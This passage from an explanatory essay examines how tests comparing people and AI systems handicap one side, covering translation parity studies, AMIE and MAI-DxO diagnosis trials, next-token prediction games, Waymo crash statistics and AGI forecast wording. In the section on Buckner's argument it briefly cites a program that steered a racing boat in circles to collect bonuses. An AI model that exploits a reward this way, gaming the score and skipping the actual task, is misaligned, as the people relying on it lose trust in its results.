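| Originally Chinese | Professional translators | 2.25 | 1.20 |
| Originally Chinese | Researchers | 1.32 | 0.94 |

Human translations were rated significantly better on texts originally written in Chinese. The machine did better on the other texts, but not significantly. The professionals saw a much larger gap than the researchers, whose preference for the human version was not significant. Toral and colleagues also reanalysed Microsoft's ratings without the texts originally written in English, and found a significant human lead there too. Those ratings were of isolated sentences, so the lack of context was not the only thing that had hidden the difference.

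They also found that the human translations in the test were not very good. One began "Take a look of the astounding architecture". They suspect inexperienced translators wrote them, or perhaps only corrected a machine's output, although Microsoft had told its translators to work from scratch. If so, the test understated what good translators can do.

The two groups later combined their work in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) and concluded that weaknesses in the test's design had produced the finding of parity. The exact size of the human lead is uncertain because each experiment had only a handful of raters and the work covered one pair of languages. But several separate improvements to the test all helped the translators, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

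### Document-level comparisons in 2025 and 2026

The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), whose methods Microsoft had followed, has since moved to evaluating whole documents. In the test reported in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), annotators, many of them professional translators, saw several passages of a document at once. For most language pairs, they marked the errors in each passage of roughly 100 words and then scored it from 0 to 100. The organisers used only texts originally written in the source language and, where they had enough material, picked the ones that looked hardest to translate.

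Human translations were in the top group for only six of the 15 language pairs that had them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or beat them in ten. These are some of the scores:

| Translation | Human | Best system |
|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 |
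| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |

Human translators are no longer certain to beat AI systems when the test uses whole documents. One likely reason is that the systems can now use the context too. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each translated more than 95% of the material as complete documents rather than piece by piece.

The human scores still depend on who did the translating. Different sponsors paid different agencies for each language, and Kocmi and colleagues note that the translations didn't necessarily get the checking that a published book or a sworn translation would. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026), a study of faulty human translations in such tests, reports that the human version came first in five of six WMT comparisons from 2022 and 2023, and in none of the three from 2024. The exception in the earlier years was Chinese to English, the pair in Microsoft's claim. In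 that comparison, the human version came 12th out of 16, with errors marked in 87% of its passages. This looks more like a bad set of translations than the limit of human skill.

Counting errors may also miss part of what good translators do. Fiction got the highest scores of any kind of text in the 2025 test, but Kocmi and colleagues suggest that a translation can have no errors and still not capture the author's voice. A 2026 study is titled *AI translation of literary texts is "fine" but readers still prefer human translations*. Even a test of whole documents can favour the machine if annotators only look for mistakes.

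WMT has held another round since 2025, and that year's systems are no longer the newest. The programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page lists a findings paper on what the organisers call contrastive dynamic human evaluation.

### Doctors in a chat window

Google's AMIE is a language-model system that asks patients about their symptoms and proposes diagnoses. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024) compared it with primary care doctors in a remote version of a standard practical exam for clinicians, in which actors play patients. Each actor consulted AMIE and a doctor by live text chat, in random order. Both then completed a questionnaire, and the actors and specialist doctors graded both AMIE and the doctor.

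AMIE listed the correct diagnosis first more often than the doctors did, and more often included it in its top three. But the paper names the chat window as the study's most notable limitation, because the doctors were not used to consulting that way. It says the study "should not be regarded as representative of usual practice".

A doctor consulting by text chat can't see the patient's face, hear their tone of voice or examine them physically. Typing also slows the doctor down. Someone who speaks 150 words a minute but types 40 can write at most 800 words in a 20-minute consultation, compared with 3,000 spoken. A language model writes long, considerate replies without the effort of typing, which may raise its grades for manner as well as for diagnosis.

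Using chat did, however, keep the actors from knowing whether they were talking to a doctor or to AMIE. If the doctors had spoken on video while AMIE typed, the actors' opinion of AI might have affected the grades they gave. Some patients also seek advice by chat. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), a follow-up study, notes reports of people using popular chat platforms for remote consultations. AMIE's lead is directly relevant to a clinic that works by chat, but it is much weaker evidence about how AMIE would compare with a doctor in a consulting room.

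The follow-up study let the actors upload photos of their skin, test results and heart tracings. This gave doctors back some of the missing information, but they still had to type.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) later tested AMIE in a real primary care clinic, where patients chatted with it before an urgent care appointment. AMIE also wrote a plan for managing each case, which neither the patient nor the doctor received directly. The doctors' plans were significantly more practical (p = 0.003) and more cost-effective (p = 0.004) than AMIE's. No conversation had to be stopped for safety reasons, and patients' attitudes to AI improved after using AMIE.

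The clinic study is consistent with doctors doing better once they can work normally, but it can't establish this, because other things had changed too. AMIE was a newer version, the patients were real, and AMIE had only the chat while the doctor had the appointment. Someone who works in the clinic should also know more about practicality and cost. Measuring how much the chat window lowers doctors' performance would take a study in which the same doctors see some patients by chat and others in person, with cases of equal difficulty.

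### Doctors without books or colleagues

Microsoft's *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) took away a different kind of help. It tests whether a doctor or an AI system can work towards a diagnosis step by step, asking questions and ordering tests before settling on an answer, and it records both accuracy and cost. This is closer to a doctor's work than a multiple-choice exam that supplies all the relevant facts at the start.

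The study ran OpenAI's o3 model alone and also with MAI-DxO, software that Microsoft designed with physicians to guide a model through the process.

| | Accuracy | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, cheaper setting | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The paper reports that MAI-DxO was four times as accurate as experienced physicians, whose accuracy was about 20%. But the physicians had to work without reference books, search engines or colleagues.

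Banning doctors from looking things up during a test can be reasonable. If they can search for an unusual case, they may find someone else's write-up of it, and the test would then measure how well they search. A closed-book exam is the right way to test what doctors know unaided. But it puts them at a greater disadvantage than a model, which learned from a large amount of medical writing in training. Doctors don't try to memorise every rare disease, because they can look one up or ask a specialist.

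The study also compared a model with purpose-built support against doctors without their usual support. The model used MAI-DxO, a harness designed with the help of doctors, which raised the accuracy of models from several companies by an average of 11 points. The physicians had to work without books and colleagues, which are roughly their equivalent of a harness.

Because the doctors worked without their usual aids, the system's fourfold lead in accuracy is a poor guide to how it would compare with a doctor at work. The doctors might still have lost with those aids, since even doubling their score would have left them at half the system's 80% accuracy. The system may well have been better at these cases under any rules, but by an unknown margin. Letting the same doctors try similar cases with their books, a search engine that excludes the original reports, and a colleague to call would give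 a better estimate.

### Guessing the next token

Language models are trained to predict the next token of a text. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, argue that tests such as answering questions or writing code are unfair to models, which were not trained specifically for them. The team, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and its collaborators, therefore tested how well people predict the next token.

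In the first experiment, 60 people made 18,530 guesses in a game on a website. Players saw part of a web page and guessed the most likely next token. The site then showed them the right token, and they guessed the one after it. It accepted only tokens in the model's vocabulary, so players couldn't lose points by typing anything else.

People guessed the token correctly 29% of the time, and GPT-3 did so 56% of the time. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which is about a thousandth of GPT-3's size, beat every player. Practice made little difference, as the seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens scored between 26% and 32%.

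The game still required people to continue a text in pieces chosen by a tokenizer, which they never normally do. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. They couldn't say how much of this came from removing the awkward pieces, because the filter also removed many rare names, which a model is more likely than a person to know.

### Getting probabilities from people

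Models don't just name one token. They give a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and their training rewards them for giving a high one to the token that actually comes next. The usual summary is perplexity. If L is the average of −log₂ of the probability given to the right token, then

perplexity = 2ᴸ

A perplexity of 12 means the predictor is, on average, about as unsure as someone choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

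No one can write down 50,000 probabilities for each word of a text, so in the second experiment 54 people compared two tokens at a time. One was the token that came next in the text, and the other was generated by the small model GPT-2. Players rated their confidence that a given token was the real one, choosing from 11 levels from 1% to 99%.

Comparisons like this are enough to recover a probability. Let h(x) be the probability that a person would give to token x, and let y be the right token. Since all the probabilities add up to 1,

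h(y) = 1 / [sum over all tokens x of h(x)/h(y)]

Suppose only three tokens are possible. The right one is "dog", and a player thinks "cat" is half as likely as "dog" and "sofa" a quarter as likely. The ratios add up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, so the player's probability for "dog" is 1/1.75, or about 57%.

With 50,000 tokens, that would still take far too many questions. But most of the sum comes from a few likely tokens, so the researchers drew a small sample of tokens from GPT-2. They divided each ratio by g(x), the probability that GPT-2 had given the token, to correct for drawing likely tokens more often:

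h(y) ≈ 1 / [average over sampled tokens x of (h(x)/h(y)) / g(x)]

This created a new problem, because players knew that the wrong option came from a language model. Someone who thought GPT-2 wrote exactly like a person would have no reason to favour either option and could answer 50% every time, whatever they expected the text to say. The researchers therefore weighted each result by GPT-2's probabilities, so that players would score highest, on average, by reporting how likely each token seemed in the text itself.

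By this measure, people again did worse than small models, including GPT-2. The researchers estimated the models' perplexity in the same way and also tried rounding the models' answers to the 11 levels.

However, some players found the scoring hard to understand, and the formula heavily penalizes people who are bad at judging small probabilities. Suppose GPT-2 and a player both give the right token a probability of 0.5 and the other token 0.001. The player thinks the other token is 500 times less likely, but the lowest available answer is 1%, which means 99 times less likely. The calculation therefore treats the other token as about five times as likely as the player thinks it is. Shlegeris and colleagues acknowledge that the human result probably reflects poor calibration as well as poor prediction.

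Their conclusion is still more credible than the earlier, opposite claim, which put human perplexity at about 12 and GPT-3's at 20.5. The human figure came from asking people how human various sentences sounded, fitting a curve to the results for weak models, and extending that curve far beyond the data.

### Does better prediction mean better language?

Small models probably do beat people at guessing the next token. The first experiment did not require people to give percentages, and its gap was large. Shlegeris and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which a group of 50 people predicted a podcast transcript with 28% accuracy, compared with 36% for GPT-2. This smaller gap suggests that the size of the difference depends on the kind of text.

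GPT-2's win doesn't show that it had a better command of English than its human opponents. People wrote much more coherently than GPT-2 did. The researchers point out that a writer needs only one sensible way to continue, while a predictor has to weigh every way the author might have continued. That includes guessing names, dates and the habits of websites. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests that models may have won partly because they store more general knowledge than people, and adds that the result doesn't rule out poor planning by the models.

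Stored knowledge is a fair advantage when the test is about predicting web text, because knowing more is part of being good at that task, but it mostly interferes with measuring how well someone understands language. The players may also have had reasonable expectations about the text that they could not express as tokens or percentages, much as listeners in the garbled-speech experiments understood more than they could write down.

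### The same rule for both sides

These tests applied the same rules to people and machines, but each rule took away something that people rely on and the machine could do without. Raters judged every translation one sentence at a time, so the translators lost the benefit of context. AMIE and the doctors used the same chat window, but the doctors had to work without an ordinary consultation or the means to look things up. The word-guessing game gave everyone the same text, but players had to calculate odds, which people don't have to do when they use language normally.

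Researchers have measured the effect of the format only for translation. When they restored the missing context, the preference for the machine fell from 49.5% to 37%. Nobody ran an equivalent test in AMIE's first study or in Microsoft's study of diagnosis, so we can't tell how much of the AI's lead in either study came from the format.

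## Which comparison supports which claim

Some of the tests so far put people at a disadvantage, and others did this to models. For each case, the table lists who had the worse input, whether that input had lost information or been recoded, what happened when someone changed the input, and the strongest claim that still holds.

| Case | Who had the worse input | What happened when the input changed | What survives |
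|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated objects | People with a 40-millisecond look (information loss) | With unlimited time, people rose from 69.8% to 98.9%, against 67.1% for five networks | Capacity: people could recognise the objects better than those networks |
| AlphaStar, January 2019 | People (information loss and recoding) | With a camera and tighter limits, AlphaStar reached Grandmaster but rated slightly below TLO | System: Grandmaster play under the stated limits |
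| SpookyBench | Models (information loss, extent unknown) | People also scored 0% at one frame a second; models still scored 0% on 30-frame files | System: the models as supplied couldn't read the videos |
| Vinoground | Models (information loss) | People lost two points with 32 frames, and most of the gap remained | Capacity: the models followed the order of events worse than people |
| Counting letters | Models (recoding) | Separated letters and room to reason raised GPT-4o-mini from 30.1% to 96.8% | System: some models miscount when they must answer at once |
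| ARC-AGI-3, format | Models (recoding) | A picture helped on one level; a later model scored 99.9% from text | Capacity: a model can play almost perfectly from numbers |
| ARC-AGI-3, memory | Models (information loss) | GPT-6 Astra rose from 62.7% to 98.6% with its maker's memory features | Capacity: the model can work out the rules |
| Translation, 2018 | Translators, because judges saw single sentences (information loss) | Preference for the machine fell from 49.5% to 37.0% on whole articles | Outcome: people produced the better articles |
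| Diagnosis | Doctors without an examination room or reference books (information loss) | Nobody changed it | System: the AI did better under those rules |

The description of a handicap tells you little about how much it will hurt performance. Seeing only sampled frames hardly affected people's performance on Vinoground, but it made them fail completely on SpookyBench.

### Capacity claims need several inputs on both sides

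Failure on a single input is weak evidence against a capacity claim. Success on a single input can mislead too, if the test taker found a shortcut. Let H(i) be the score people get on input i, and M(i) the model's score. The comparison that bears on capacity is between each side's best result,

max H(i) and max M(i)

where i ranges over the inputs that give away no part of the answer. A tester who tries one input per side doesn't know either maximum. A tester who varies only the model's input knows one of them, and has tilted the comparison towards the model. On the older ARC puzzles, for example, researchers tested o3 with both text and images but people only with images. Pictures probably suit people best, but that is an assumption about H, and on SpookyBench the human score turned out to depend entirely on the frame rate.

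The best of several scores is also partly luck. If six runs measure the same ability and each has a typical error of three points, the highest score will overstate that ability by nearly four points on average. Testers can avoid this by choosing the input on one set of items and reporting the score on another.

Changing the test conditions can reverse the result of a comparison. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a study by Lakretz and colleagues in which people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects in deeply nested sentences. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When Lampinen added a few worked examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on more deeply nested sentences than the people had faced.

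### Overlooked abilities

The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that a model that fails a test must lack the ability the test was meant to measure. They describe three kinds of obstacle, any of which can cause a failure on its own.

A task may require abilities beyond the one it is meant to test. Hu and Frank asked models which of two sentences was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and had them answer 1 or 2. They also checked which sentence the model gave the higher probability, without asking it a question. Models often scored higher with the second method, because a model can be sensitive to grammar without being able to answer questions about it.

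The model may also have too little computation available, as when testers don't let it reason before answering. Or one process inside the model may interfere with another. For example, small networks trained on a type of arithmetic can learn a general method and still get new problems wrong, because answers they memorised earlier interfere with the method until later training removes them.

Millière and Rathkopf also criticise mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model which succeeds by an unhuman method hasn't really succeeded. They judge a method by whether it is general. An unfamiliar procedure that works for any two numbers counts as competence at addition, while a giant table of memorised sums does not. By that test, GPT-6 Astra is playing the game when it turns ARC boards into coordinates and short rules, although no person would play it that way.

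The strongest objection is that a determined defender can dismiss any failure by calling the obstacle auxiliary. Webb and colleagues reported that models matched people on letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" When Lewis and Mitchell scrambled the alphabet, the models did worse. Webb's group argued that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which models do badly without tools, so the drop is weak evidence about their ability to reason by analogy. But a critic can reply that keeping track of positions is part of solving this kind of analogy.

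Millière and Rathkopf count an obstacle as auxiliary if it is conceptually separate from the ability in question and the failure comes from parts of the system that don't explain its successes. Checking this requires looking inside the model, and they admit that researchers can find a pattern there that contributes little to what the model does.

An easier rule to apply is that anyone who blames the input for a low score should change the input and show that the score recovers. The letter-counting researchers did this by separating the letters. Nobody has yet shown that a model does better on SpookyBench when every frame is certain to reach it, so the input explanation is still a hypothesis there.

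Linguists traditionally dismiss a speaker's slips as performance errors, while a model's slips count against it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) argues that if human competence is closer to human performance than linguists have assumed, people's errors under matched conditions should count against them too.

### An inflated picture of people

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, calls this double standard anthropofabulation, which means defining a mental ability by its human version while exaggerating how well people do. Buckner takes the idea from research on animals, where experimenters have tested children on a familiar caregiver's lap and chimpanzees with strangers behind a plastic screen, then attributed the difference in results to species.

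Buckner considers four common complaints about neural networks: that they need too much data, misclassify adversarial examples, can't explain their decisions, and exploit the scoring instead of solving the problem. He argues that people do much the same in each case. For exploiting the score, critics cite a program that steered a racing boat in endless circles to collect bonuses. Buckner compares it to Fallout 4 players who spent twelve hours building and dismantling tens of thousands of copper statues because each one earned a little experience. As for explaining decisions, people readily justify choices they never made when an experimenter secretly swaps the item they picked.

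The "100%" that ARC Prize listed for people on ARC-AGI-3 is a clearly inflated human score. Kang and colleagues found another on MMVP, a benchmark of paired questions about images. The published human score is 95.7%, counting a pair only if both answers are right. Their participants got only 82.5% on a sample of the questions, even when each question was scored singly and in the most favourable viewing condition.

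The main weakness in Buckner's argument is that a flaw shared by humans and AI need not be equally large in both. He notes that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played over 100 million games against itself, while its human opponent Lee Sedol could not have played more than 50,000. His reply to the general complaint that AI needs far more data than people do is that common sense undercounts human experience. At ten or so images a second, an infant gets about 6,000 views of a toy in ten minutes, and the brain replays them in sleep, so he would count the episode as tens of thousands of examples. But successive views of one toy are nearly identical, and Lee would have had to replay every game of his career about 2,000 times to match AlphaGo's total.

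Similarly, the Fallout players presumably knew that they were exploiting a loophole and could have gone back to the story. Buckner wants fairer comparisons and doesn't claim to have proved that networks think as people do. His correction also addresses only bias in favor of people. A tester who looked only for that bias would have missed the cases of the doctors without reference books and the translators judged one sentence at a time, whose scores were probably too low.

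### Should a general intelligence cope with any format?

The opposing view, which came up in the dispute over ARC-AGI-3, is that a general intelligence should cope with almost any format, so making allowances for format misses the point. There is good reason for this view, because much of the work people hope to give AI arrives in awkward forms, such as scanned invoices and badly labelled spreadsheets. If someone has to tidy the input first, that person is doing part of the work.

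People fail the same standard. They failed on SpookyBench's slowest videos, and they would fail on token numbers. So unless we conclude that people lack general intelligence, we have to specify which formats the standard covers.

Whether a failure counts as evidence against generality depends partly on whether the input lost information or was only recoded. Failing when the information is missing is not evidence against generality, but a capable mind with time and ordinary tools can often convert recoded input. A person given an image as a 64-by-64 grid of digits could colour in the cells with pencils, and a model that can run code can do the equivalent. If the model has the time and tools to do this and still fails, that gives real support to the claim that it lacks some generality. If it had to answer immediately with a single number, the failure mostly reflects the rules of the test.

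### Products in the form people use them

The right test of a system claim uses the product's own harness, normal settings and usual input. Giving the person and the model the same input would test a setup that nobody uses. Suppose a factory is choosing between a guard and a video model to watch for a lamp that flashes briefly. If testers showed the guard only the model's sampled frames, both would miss the same flashes and tie. But on the job the guard would watch the live picture, so the tie wouldn't help the factory choose.

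Settings that seem like technical details are also part of the product. When Kang and colleagues cut the number of tokens the model Qwen2.5-7B used for each image from 1,280 to 16, its accuracy fell from 88% to 76%. A company that runs the smaller setting to save money is selling a weaker product under the same model name.

The main objection is that what counts as "customary" keeps changing. Google changed how some Gemini models receive video in September 2026, so a claim about the earlier arrangement no longer applied to anyone who switched. A developer could also create a special setting for a benchmark and describe it as normal. Testers can address the first problem by giving the version and date, and the second by insisting on the setting that an ordinary customer gets without asking, which is close to the rule Chollet proposed for ARC-AGI-3.

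People don't have one usual way of viewing an image either. Kang and colleagues recommend showing people the question first and letting them look for as long as they like, since this best matches how models take such tests. For benchmarks about small details, the researchers also recommend letting people zoom in, as anyone would on a phone.

### Driverless cars and human drivers

For an outcome claim, it hardly matters whether the two sides have the same senses. Waymo's driverless taxis carry lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, while human drivers rely mainly on their eyes and mirrors. Switching off the lidar would not make the comparison fairer, because a crash does the same harm whatever the driver could sense. The conditions of use do have to match, which means similar roads, the same definition of a crash, and the same distance driven.

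In September, Waymo (2026) reported that over 270 million miles its cars had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 86% fewer that injured cyclists, than human drivers would have had. An earlier release, covering 220.6 million miles up to March, gives the rates in crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault.

| Result of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
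| Any injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | −82% |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | −94% |

The benchmark comes from police records and mileage data for the places where Waymo operates. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The choice of roads matters because the human injury rate is 7.25 in San Francisco and 2.03 in Phoenix. Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco is 90% lower than the human rate there, but it would be 66% lower if compared with the human rate in Phoenix.

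Another adjustment accounts for injury crashes that people never report to the police, which Waymo estimates at 32% of the total. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.7, and there would still be a reduction of about 73%.

The benchmark doesn't account for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night, and neither Waymo's figures nor the benchmark's include much driving in snow. Waymo says there is "no perfect 'apples-to-apples' comparison" with the data available. The reductions also vary by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below the benchmark, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48% below it.

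For a long time, most analysis of Waymo's safety came from Waymo itself. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* quotes a defender who agreed that outside work would be more credible, but pointed out that the data was open and "no one else has picked up the baton". The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, has since published its own analysis. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and finds 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers had.

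Deciding which crashes to count was the hard part. Companies had to report even a scraped underside in a car park, whereas about half of all crashes involving human drivers go unreported. The IIHS researchers therefore read 736 reports from several companies and kept the 22% that a reasonable person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of those crashes, or 1.3 per million miles, which implies a rate of about 4 for human drivers. If the same 22% applied to Waymo alone, counting every report would have raised its rate to almost 6, and human drivers would have looked safer than Waymo's cars.

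That sorting required judgement. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data. Still, two groups using different definitions arrived at almost the same figure for injury crashes, so Waymo's choices are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman says that nobody has enough data to know anything about fatalities, and that it will take a billion miles. The arithmetic supports his caution. The United States has 36,640 traffic deaths a year over a little more than three trillion miles driven, or about 1.1 per 100 million miles. A fleet as deadly as the average driver would be expected to have three deaths in 270 million miles, but could easily have one or six by chance. The evidence on serious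 injuries is much firmer. Waymo's percentages imply about three such crashes up to March, compared with 50 expected from the benchmark, and a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance alone.

Critics also disagree about which human driver to compare with. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* points out that the average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and sets out two stricter standards. One is an imaginary driver who is always sober and attentive, which Waymo has used in other work. The other is Koopman's "careful and competent" driver, who also adapts to the context. The average is a reasonable choice for a claim about how many injuries a city would avoid, because drunk and distracted drivers cause some of the current injuries. A more exact comparison would use the drivers the robotaxi replaces. If those are mostly professional drivers, comparing with the general average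 may overstate the robotaxi's benefit.

A report by Impact NYC tried that comparison. It found that Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes overall than New York's existing for-hire vehicles, but a significantly higher rate of serious or fatal ones. Miller, who writes Changing Lanes, says the finding is wrong. Waymo says that no public data on taxi and ride-hailing drivers is good enough for such a comparison. Waymo's cars also had so few serious crashes that classifying one or two differently would change their rate considerably.

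### What a report must disclose

Readers can check a comparison only if they know what the humans and the AI were each given. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state how many people took the test, how they were recruited, their qualifications, and what resources they could use. If a report has no human baseline, it should explain why one would be inappropriate or unfeasible. Kang and colleagues add details that matter for images: how long people looked, whether they saw the question first, the image's size and resolution, the viewing distance, the answer format, and how much participants agreed.

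The number of answer options also affects accuracy. When Kang and colleagues gave people the original two to five options instead of two, accuracy in the most favourable condition fell from 73.6% to 57.8%. Much of that drop comes from fewer lucky guesses, but a reader who didn't know the number of options could easily mistake it for a difference in ability.

Published reports rarely come close to this standard. Of the 101 reports in Kang and colleagues' review, 52 had no human baseline, 28 gave a human score without saying how many people it came from, and 21 gave both the score and the number of people. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three of developers' own reports from spring 2025 against the STREAM standard and found many details reported inconsistently and a few missing from all three.

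Neither checklist fully covers the model's side of the cases in the table. A report on those cases would also need to give the number of frames that reached the model (not just the file's frame rate), the harness and its version, what the harness deleted, and whether the model could reason or run code. It should also specify what the human score is meant to show. Chakraborty and colleagues state that theirs shows only that the tasks are solvable, which gives readers less reason to treat it as the limit of human ability.

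A claim about capacity needs the results for every input the testers tried, including those that made no difference, because readers otherwise can't tell a typical score from the best of many. A claim about outcomes often needs a figure for the amount of use. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but other companies don't, so IIHS could count 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and ten for Zoox but couldn't calculate either company's crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead, which lets it cover all the companies without mileage data but can't show whether any of them is safer than a human driver.

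## What input gaps tell a forecaster, and arguments about when AGI arrives

Like a comparison of scores, the forecasting question "When will AI beat the best StarCraft players?" has no definite answer until someone decides what input the AI may receive and how fast it may act. Some forecasting questions include an input clause, which settles part of this by specifying the form in which the AI gets the material.

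### StarCraft from a video of the screen

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* One of the 32 tasks they asked about was to win at least half of its StarCraft II games against the best human players, with "a video of the screen" as the AI's input. A task counted as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

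The median answers were a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2021 and 90% by 2026. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives early 2023 as the 50% date for the same survey, apparently because it combined the answers differently.

AlphaStar never met the input clause, because it received lists of units instead of a picture. Other people had written looser questions. Metaculus' *When will an AI system score an impressive defeat*, on a site where the public makes forecasts, required only an impressive win over a professional. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, later judged whether the researchers' own item had come true. The date depends on the conditions:

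| Condition | When AI met it |
|---|---|
| An impressive defeat of a professional | 24 January 2019 |
| Better than 99.8% of online players, with a camera and action limits | Autumn 2019 |
| Beats the very best players half the time, with any input | Not by February 2023, in Levermore's judgement |
| The same, from a video of the screen | Not by February 2023 |

Metaculus forecasters had expected the first of these in August 2019, about six months after it happened. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, says AI reached professional level in 2018, but adds that it compares less favourably with humans if it may not give commands faster than a person can. *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards* (2020) argues more generally that such matches are impressive but hard to interpret, partly because humans and AI use different interfaces.

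Levermore at first counted the survey item as met. A commenter on Levermore's forum post then pointed out that AlphaStar had beaten 99.8% of players but not the champions. Levermore changed the verdict because of the word "best" in the item, not because of the input clause.

Another commenter thought the item could be judged either way. AlphaStar didn't take screen pixels as input, but a lab could probably have trained an image classifier to turn pixels into the lists AlphaStar used. A version without speed limits could probably have beaten anyone. On this reading, the word "feasible" greatly weakens the input clause, because a lab only needs to be able to add the missing part within a year.

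That is a fair reading of the wording, but it makes the item very hard to score. Labs largely lost interest in StarCraft after 2019, so the lack of a demonstration is weak evidence about whether one was possible. The researchers also gave a 90% chance that AI would beat people at the phone game Angry Birds within six years. Levermore marked that milestone as not met, mostly because no lab seemed to have tried.

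The dispute had a surprisingly small effect on the forecasters' record. Levermore used the Brier score, which is the average squared distance between the forecast and the outcome:

B = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability given to item i, and oᵢ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. According to a note on the edited post, changing the verdicts on StarCraft and one other item raised the score from 0.19 to 0.21. By Levermore's method, the StarCraft forecast was 50%, so changing its verdict had no effect, because (0.5 − 1)² equals (0.5 − 0)². The other item, about an AI explaining its moves in a game, had a forecast of 10%. Its squared error rose by 0.80, from 0.01 to 0.81, which added 0.025 to the average over 32 items and accounts for the whole change. An ambiguous clause therefore affects the score most when the forecaster was confident.

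The wording is still ambiguous without the clause. The survey's Atari item required an AI to outperform professional game testers on "all Atari games" without game-specific knowledge, but didn't specify the input. In 2020, DeepMind's program Agent57 beat the human baseline on all 57 games in the standard set. Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, checked the item clause by clause and concluded that the task was more likely than not feasible. Three years later, Levermore marked it as not met.

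Grace also quotes a description of how testers obtained the human scores. The testers matched the sensory input of people and programs by turning the sound off for the people, who had only about two hours to practise each game.

### The Atari game in "weakly general AI"

Since January 2020, Metaculus has asked *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). A single system must meet four conditions. It must pass a weak form of the Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns in the Winograd Schema Challenge, and reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics "using just images of the exam pages". It must also learn to reach all 24 rooms of the 1984 Atari game Montezuma's Revenge in under 100 hours of play, using "just visual inputs and standard controls".

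In late October 2025, the median forecast among about 1,700 forecasters was 17 October 2027. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the AI commentator Ethan Mollick counted three of the four conditions as met, leaving only the Atari game. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the pronouns and GPT-4 with the SAT. The question requires one system to meet all four conditions, and GPT-3 couldn't take in an image of an exam page. A 2026 model could probably meet the three he counted, so combining results from different models may not matter much for those conditions.

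So the date for "weakly general AI" had become mostly a date for one old video game, which most readers wouldn't expect from the title. The visual clause doesn't seem to be the hardest part. Agent57 played from the screen and beat the human baseline on this game in 2020. But it was built only for Atari and needed far more than 100 hours of play, and beating the baseline doesn't require exploring all 24 rooms. Allowing separate systems and unlimited practice would probably move the date more than replacing the screen with text.

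Forecasters don't always give a later date when a clause is stricter. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) allows less than 30 minutes of learning rather than 100 hours, yet its estimate was 29 April 2026. Only 62 people had answered, possibly at a different time, and the question doesn't require the same system to pass an exam.

A clause can also be both strict and easy to apply. In *10k challenge*, vjeux offers $10,000 for an AI that wins the game Gambonanza. The AI may read only pixels, not the game's memory, and must play with the mouse. The game is turn-based, so nobody needs to argue about reaction times, as people did with AlphaStar. The author also reserves the right to switch games if Gambonanza's rules and strategies turn up in training data.

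Questions about AGI itself usually have no clause about inputs. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers. Of these, 1,714 answered a question about when "unaided machines" would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. It isn't clear whether a harness people built for the job would count as aid.

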